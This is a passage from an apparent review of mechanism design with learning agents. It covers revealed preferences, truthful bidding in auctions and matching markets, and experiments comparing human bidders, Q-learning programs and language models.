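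This works for an agent using any no-regret method, because such an agent can't keep choosing the worse action for long. But halving the error takes about four times as many rounds, whereas it takes only one more offer if the agent responds immediately and honestly. The designer also pays about 1 per round while learning. And the no-regret assumption excludes an agent that would accept steady losses now to get larger payments later.

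### Several agents

With several agents, the difference in reward between one agent's actions can depend on what the others do. Zhang and colleagues therefore study one agent at a time while fixing the others' actions. The designer tells each of the others which action to take and pays it 2 for obeying, which is more than it could gain by disobeying when all rewards lie between 0 and 1. The designer repeats this for every combination of the others' actions, so ten agents with two actions each would need 10 × 2⁹ = 5,120 separate experiments.

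Once the designer knows the gaps, it can steer the agents towards the outcome that is best for it after payments. Its average result falls short of the best achievable by an amount that shrinks as T^(−1/4). The earlier work on steering no-regret learners assumed the mediator already knew the game.

However, a designer who wants to maximise the agents' total reward needs information that these experiments can't provide. In the prisoner's dilemma from the previous section, agent 1's reward is 1 − c₁ + 3c₂, where cᵢ is 1 if agent i cooperates and 0 if it defects. Agent 1 doesn't control c₂, so the term 3c₂ never affects its choices. The designer can learn that cooperating lowers an agent's own reward by 1, but not that it raises the other agent's reward by 3. If the rewards were 1 − c₁ and 1 − c₂, the agents would respond to every payment in the same way, but cooperation would lower the total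 reward instead of raising it.

Zhang and colleagues consider the kind of differences they can learn "sufficient for most practical purposes". That is true for their designer, whose objective depends directly on the agents' actions. But a benevolent designer couldn't tell from the agents' behaviour whether cooperation was worth paying for.

The designer could find out by letting agent 1's choice determine what agent 2 does. For example, it could offer agent 1 a choice between 2 in cash and a promise to pay agent 2 to cooperate. If agent 1 gives up the cash, it must value agent 2's cooperation at more than 2. The bridge permit in the first section worked similarly, because a driver who bought it also kept the other driver off the bridge.

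Snow and Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Data-Driven Automated Mechanism Design using Multi-Agent Revealed Preferences*, try to reach the highest total reward using only the agents' behaviour. They build on *revealed preference*, a method economists use to test whether any reward function could explain a consumer's purchases. Suppose apples cost 1 and loaves cost 2, and a shopper spends 10 on 2 apples and 4 loaves. The next week the prices are reversed, and the shopper spends 10 on 4 apples and 2 loaves. Each week, the other basket would have cost only 8. The shopper seems to prefer each basket to the other, so no reward function that always values having more can explain both purchases.

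Snow and Krishnamurthy extend the test to groups. Their designer can adjust the rules and see the agents' strategies, including the probability of each action if they randomise. The designer assumes the agents reach a Nash equilibrium under each set of rules. A linear program then checks whether any set of reward functions, one for each agent, would make the observed play maximise the agents' total reward. If none would, the program measures how far the play is from passing this test, a distance called the *Pareto gap*. The designer changes all the rules slightly in a random direction, checks whether the gap falls, and adjusts the rules accordingly. Snow and Krishnamurthy prove that this process converges to rules with the smallest possible gap.

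They describe the resulting equilibria as socially optimal when the gap is zero. But a zero gap only shows that some rewards would make the observed play optimal, and these may not be the agents' real rewards. Two agents who always defect could be in a prisoner's dilemma, or each could have rewards that don't depend on what the other does, in which case defecting is best for both. A failed test is firmer evidence, because it means no reward functions of the kind assumed would make the observed play optimal.

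## Do people and machines respond to mechanisms as the theory assumes?

A guarantee of truthfulness is useful only if agents work out that honesty is best and act on it. This should be easy in a second-price auction, where an honest bid is a dominant strategy, but many people in laboratory experiments bid something else.

### People in second-price auctions

In these experiments, the experimenters give each participant a private value for an imaginary item and pay the winner that value minus the price, so they know what an honest bid would be. Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025) collected the published results in *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*. In Kagel and Levin's 1993 experiments, with groups of five or ten bidders, 67 per cent of bids were above the bidder's value, 27 per cent equal to it and 6 per cent below. In a 2017 experiment by Shengwu Li, about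 half of the bids were honest and about 40 per cent were too high.

Bidding slightly too much costs little on average, which may be why people keep doing it. Suppose a bidder values an item at 6 and faces two honest rivals, whose values are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 12. A bid of 6.60 changes the result only if the higher rival bid is between 6 and 6.60, which happens in about one auction in 20. The bidder then wins the item but pays up to 0.60 more than it is worth to them. The average loss is 0.016 per auction, while honest bidding earns an average of 0.50. Parkes's learning bidders also had difficulty distinguishing an honest bid from a nearly honest one.

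### Auctions that make the best strategy obvious

In an ascending clock auction, the price rises in small steps, and each bidder decides at every step whether to stay or leave. The last bidder left wins and pays the price at which the previous one left. Staying until the price reaches one's value gives the same result as bidding that value in a sealed second-price auction, but people do it more reliably than they bid their value in the sealed auction.

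Li (2017), in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, explains the difference with a stricter kind of dominance. A strategy s is *obviously dominant* if, at any point where the agent could first depart from it to follow another strategy s′,

min uᵢ(s, a₋ᵢ) ≥ max uᵢ(s′, a₋ᵢ),

where the minimum and maximum each cover everything the other agents might do, given what the agent has seen so far. In other words, the worst result of following the strategy is at least as good as the best result of departing from it. Ordinary dominance compares s and s′ only for the same behaviour by the others. A mechanism is *obviously strategy-proof* if every agent has an obviously dominant strategy.

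The table applies this test to a bidder with a value of 10.

| Choice | Worst result of the honest strategy | Best result of departing from it |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed auction: bid 10 or 12 | Loses, reward 0 | Wins at a price of 0, reward 10 |
| Clock at 6: stay or leave | Leaves later at 10, reward 0 | Leaves now, reward 0 |
| Clock at 10: leave or stay | Leaves now, reward 0 | Wins at 10, reward 0 |

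The sealed auction fails the test because, to see that bidding 12 is a mistake, the bidder has to notice that a bid of 10 would also have won at a price of 0, and then make the same comparison at every other price. In the clock auction, the bidder only has to see that leaving early gives up any chance of a gain and that staying past 10 can't bring one.

Shah and colleagues estimated how far people's bids were from honest ones in three versions of the auction. The average error was 9.3 per cent of the average honest bid in the sealed version, 5.8 per cent with a clock that didn't show when other bidders dropped out, and 3.5 per cent with a clock that did. These estimates come from fitting a model to published averages, so the ranking of the three versions is more reliable than the exact numbers.

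Both clock auctions are obviously strategy-proof, so Li's definition can't explain the difference between them, and it may not explain their advantage over sealed bids either. *Engineering Simplicity* (Zhu, Shah and Parkes, 2026) cites a 2022 experiment by Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch that tested the features of a clock auction separately. People bid better when they could watch the price rise and see others leave. Letting them decide step by step had no significant further effect, although that feature is what makes the honest strategy obviously dominant. A seller can rely on the finding that clocks help people without accepting Li's explanation.

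### Misreporting in truthful matching

Many school systems use *deferred acceptance* to assign students, and so does the programme that places new doctors in American hospitals. Each student applies to their first choice. Each school provisionally keeps the applicants it ranks highest, up to its number of places, and rejects the rest, who then apply to their next choice. The process ends when there are no more rejections. Because acceptances are provisional, a student rejected by their first choice can still displace a lower-ranked applicant at their second. Applying to a favourite first therefore doesn't reduce the chance of a place elsewhere, and honesty is a dominant strategy for students.

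Rees-Jones and Skowronek (2018), in *An experimental investigation of preference misrepresentation in the residency match*, tested whether medical students understood that ranking truthfully was in their interest. They recruited 1,714 students from 25 medical schools, days after the deadline for ranking real hospital programmes under the same mechanism. Each student competed with 49 simulated applicants for 50 places in five imaginary programmes, each of which paid a gift card of a different value. Payments for taking part ranged from $5 to $50. Every student had some chance at every programme, so any ranking that didn't follow the value of the cards lowered the expected payment. 23 per cent of students submitted such a ranking.

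Misreporting was related to the students' randomly assigned test scores in the exercise and to their results on a reasoning test. Schools often adopt truthful mechanisms to stop skilled strategists from gaining an advantage, but part of that advantage remains if some students don't recognise that honesty is best.

Misreporting is harder to detect in a real match, because only the applicants know their true preferences. The Israeli match for master's degrees in psychology offers an unusually clear test, because applicants can rank the same programme twice, with and without funding. The funding has no conditions and the mechanism keeps the rankings private, but *The Limits of Incentives in Economic Matching Procedures* finds that applicants often ranked the unfunded place higher. They may have feared that asking for money would hurt their chances. According to *Strategic Behavior in a Strategy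 Proof Environment*, the organisers had stressed in many ways that honesty was safe, and applicants had a long time to learn the rules.

Surveys give weaker evidence. In *Misunderstanding the Match* (2020), Schnapp, Ulrich and colleagues surveyed 140 students at one American medical school, and 63 per cent said that how competitive they thought they were would influence their rankings at least moderately. But a changed ranking may reflect a changed preference. In *Response to "Misunderstanding the Match"* (2021), the same researchers accept that students may reasonably move a programme up after it shows strong interest in them.

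Participants also have some reason to distrust a designer who tells them to be honest. *Designing Simple Mechanisms* (2024) points out that when Google began selling advertisements through the generalised second-price auction, it wrongly claimed that bidding one's true value was a dominant strategy. In this auction, the highest bidder gets the best position and pays the second-highest bid for each click, the second-highest bidder gets the next position and pays the third-highest bid, and so on. Suppose the top position brings 100 clicks and the next one 90, and an advertiser who values a click at 10 faces bids of 8 and 2. Bidding 10 wins the top position and a profit of 100 × (10 − 8) = 200, while bidding 5 wins the second position and a profit of 90 × (10 − 2) = 720.

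### Learning programs as bidders

Programs that learn by trial and error don't need to understand an auction, but they may settle on bids that the theory doesn't predict. Many studies use *Q-learning*, in which a program updates only its estimate for the action it has just taken, as Parkes's learning bidders do.

Banchio and Skrzypacz, in *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design* (2022), simulated a long series of auctions between two such programs with the same fixed value for the item. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024) explains that bidding the full value is an equilibrium in a single first-price auction of this kind. The programs instead settled on low bids in first-price auctions, though they learned to bid competitively in second-price auctions.

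Suppose both programs value the item at 10, bid in whole numbers and currently bid 2. A random draw settles ties, so each earns 4 on average. In a first-price auction, a program earns more only by raising its bid to 3, 4 or 5. In a second-price auction, every bid from 3 to 10 wins at a price of 2 and earns 8. A program that experiments at random is therefore more likely to discover that a higher bid earns more in a second-price auction than in a first-price one.

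The auctions also differ in whether the winner can gain by lowering its bid. If one program bids 5 while the other still bids 2, the winner of a first-price auction can increase its reward from 5 to 7 by lowering its bid to 3. In a second-price auction, the winner pays 2 either way, so it has no reason to lower its bid. When the two programs' bids become equal again, they tend to be lower in the first-price auction.

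The seller can counter this by announcing the winning bid after each auction. Doing so made the first-price auctions competitive again. The announcement keeps the programs' estimates up to date, as does the feedback that Banchio and Mantegazza recommend.

Researchers disagree about how far these results apply to real markets. *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* (2023) attributes the lower revenue in first-price auctions to specific, identical Q-learning programs. *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (2023) objects that the main bidding systems on advertising platforms solve a different problem. These systems use methods such as *budget pacing*, which adjusts bids to spread a fixed budget over many auctions. If the finding comes from Q-learning and not from the auction format, a platform that relies on it could choose the wrong format.

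Kolumbus and Nisan's results support this objection. When their programs took account of what every bid would have earned, it was the second-price auctions that ended in low prices. Their bidders also had different values from each other, so the algorithm is not the only possible reason for the contrast. But the two sets of simulations together show that knowing the bidders are learning programs is not enough for a seller to choose between the formats.

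### Language models as bidders

A language model can draw on what it learned in training, so it doesn't need many auctions to find a good bid. Zhu and colleagues tested several models in second-price auctions with three bidders, whose values for the item ranged from $0 to $49. Under the usual description of the rules, GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash bid almost exactly their true values, with an average error of $0.03. The researchers then described the same rules differently, calling the payment a "price to win" set by the other bids.

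| Model | Average error, usual description | Average error, "price to win" description |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | $0.00 | $0.00 |
| GPT-5 mini | $0.00 | $0.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | $0.00 | $8.70 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $0.12 | $2.24 |

Claude Sonnet 5 often wrongly treated the auction as a first-price one and correctly calculated that format's equilibrium bid. With a value of 30, for example, it would bid two-thirds of that, or 20. The new description was accurate, and Zhu and colleagues based it on work that tries to make truthfulness easier to recognise. A description that helps people could therefore mislead a capable model.

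Shah and colleagues also tested GPT-5 mini. Its average error in second-price auctions was 0.2 per cent of the average honest bid. In the clock auctions, it stated the dominant strategy but never completed the step-by-step procedure, so the researchers could not record any bids. They also ran auctions in which the item was worth the same to everyone, but each bidder had only a noisy estimate of its value. Honest bidding is not a dominant strategy in these auctions. In the second-price version, GPT-5 mini's bids were 15 per cent away from the theoretical benchmark, compared with about 18 per cent for people.

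Zhu and colleagues ran their main experiments on four older models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 27B, because these still made enough mistakes to study. The models tended to bid too little, often planning to bid just below their value to keep a profit, as if they were in a first-price auction. A clock format reduced the average underbid of all four, and Gemma's fell from $5.30 to $0.30.

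Changes to the prompt had mixed effects on these models:

- Setting out what happens if the bid wins and if it loses reduced the average error from $3.20 to $1.29.
- Explaining that a bid determines whether the bidder wins, but not the price, reduced it from $3.20 to $1.95.
- Asking the models to consider what the other bidders would do increased it from $3.16 to $3.93.

The first two effects are statistically significant on their own but narrowly miss the usual threshold after a correction for all 20 prompts tested. They also provide little evidence about newer models, which had almost no errors left to correct.

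The older models bid better after reading that their bid did not set the price, but none of the 600 plans they then wrote repeated this argument in the form the researchers searched for. When another prompt asked the models to think about the worst case for each bid, they mentioned worst cases far more often, but their bids did not detectably improve on average. A designer who wants to know whether agents understand a mechanism should therefore check what they do as well as what they write.

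### Language models in matching markets

*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in markets with five applicants and five places. Each agent knew everyone's preferences, which made it easier to see when lying would help. The study ran 100 trials in each setting and counted a report as truthful only if the whole ranking matched the agent's true preferences.

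The study compared deferred acceptance with two other rules. *Random serial dictatorship* lets applicants choose one at a time in a random order, and honesty is again a dominant strategy. *Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance* finds applicants who caused someone else's rejection at a school that later rejected them too, removes that school from their lists, and runs deferred acceptance again. This can give applicants better places overall, but an applicant can sometimes gain by lying.

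| Rule | Is honesty a dominant strategy? | Truthful reports, people | Truthful reports, language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred acceptance | Yes | About 55% | 95% |
| Efficiency-adjusted version | No | About 70% | 87% |
| Random serial dictatorship | Yes | 40–60% | 99–100% |

The first two rows compare people and models on similar preferences with the same instructions. The last row is a rougher comparison because the instructions differed.

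In *top trading cycles*, applicants in effect trade their priorities at different schools. Honesty is a dominant strategy under this rule, but Gemini 2.5 Flash was truthful only about 70 to 90 per cent of the time in most settings. The wording mattered here too. Truthfulness and efficiency were both lower when Hoshino and colleagues described the market as one for jobs instead of school or nursery places. GPT-5.2, which they ran with its extended reasoning switched off, accounted for most of the drop.

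The models also took advantage of rules that reward lying. Under the *Boston mechanism*, schools make their acceptances final in each round, so an applicant rejected by a popular first choice may find the second choice already full. The models often misreported their preferences under this rule, and those that did tended to get better places. Under the efficiency-adjusted rule, the models misreported less often and rarely gained by it.

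Some models named the mechanism or its dominant strategy although the instructions mentioned neither, so part of their success may come from recognising well-known rules. A computer-designed mechanism, such as the lottery for the divorcing couple's painting, would be as unfamiliar to a language model as to a person. These experiments don't show whether a model would find the honest strategy in such a mechanism.

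### Simpler rules or a model of behaviour

A designer who expects mistakes can make the best strategy easier to recognise, or measure how agents behave and choose the rules that work best for them.

The clock auction is the best evidence for simplifying a mechanism. It improved bidding among people and in all four of Zhu and colleagues' older models, although people tend to bid too much and most of these models bid too little, so the designer didn't have to know which mistake to expect. Explanations alone are less dependable. In deferred acceptance, a short statement that a rejection only redirects an application reduced the older models' ranking errors from 4.2 to 0.2 per cent of school pairs. But misreporting persisted in Israel despite a long effort to explain the rules, and one accurate description misled Claude Sonnet 5.

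Simplification is also not always possible. Deferred acceptance has no obviously strategy-proof version in general, but one exists if the schools' priorities fit together in a particular way. Zhu and colleagues built such a version, which asks students whether a given school is their favourite among those left. The older models answered wrongly in 0 to 8 per cent of decisions. This error rate can't be compared directly with their errors in complete rankings, so the experiment doesn't show that the simpler version worked better.

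The case for measuring behaviour is strongest in matching. Only deferred acceptance guarantees that honesty is best, so a designer relying on theory alone would prefer it to the efficiency-adjusted rule and expect it to produce more honest reports. In the experiments on people, however, the efficiency-adjusted rule produced more honest reports.

But a model built from measured behaviour applies only to the agents it describes. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash reversed the order of the two rules and were more honest under deferred acceptance. Language models are also unreliable for predicting how people will behave. Shah and colleagues found that GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash largely reproduced the order in which people find auction formats difficult, but not the size or usual direction of people's errors. GPT-5 mini made almost no mistakes, so its results could not be used to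 rank the private-value formats.

A simple rule with a dominant strategy is therefore the safer choice when one exists, especially if the designer doesn't know who or what will take part. When none exists, the designer has to measure behaviour, and measure it again when the participants change. A school district that chose the efficiency-adjusted rule because parents were more honest under it would need to check whether that still held if many parents began asking language models to fill in their rankings.
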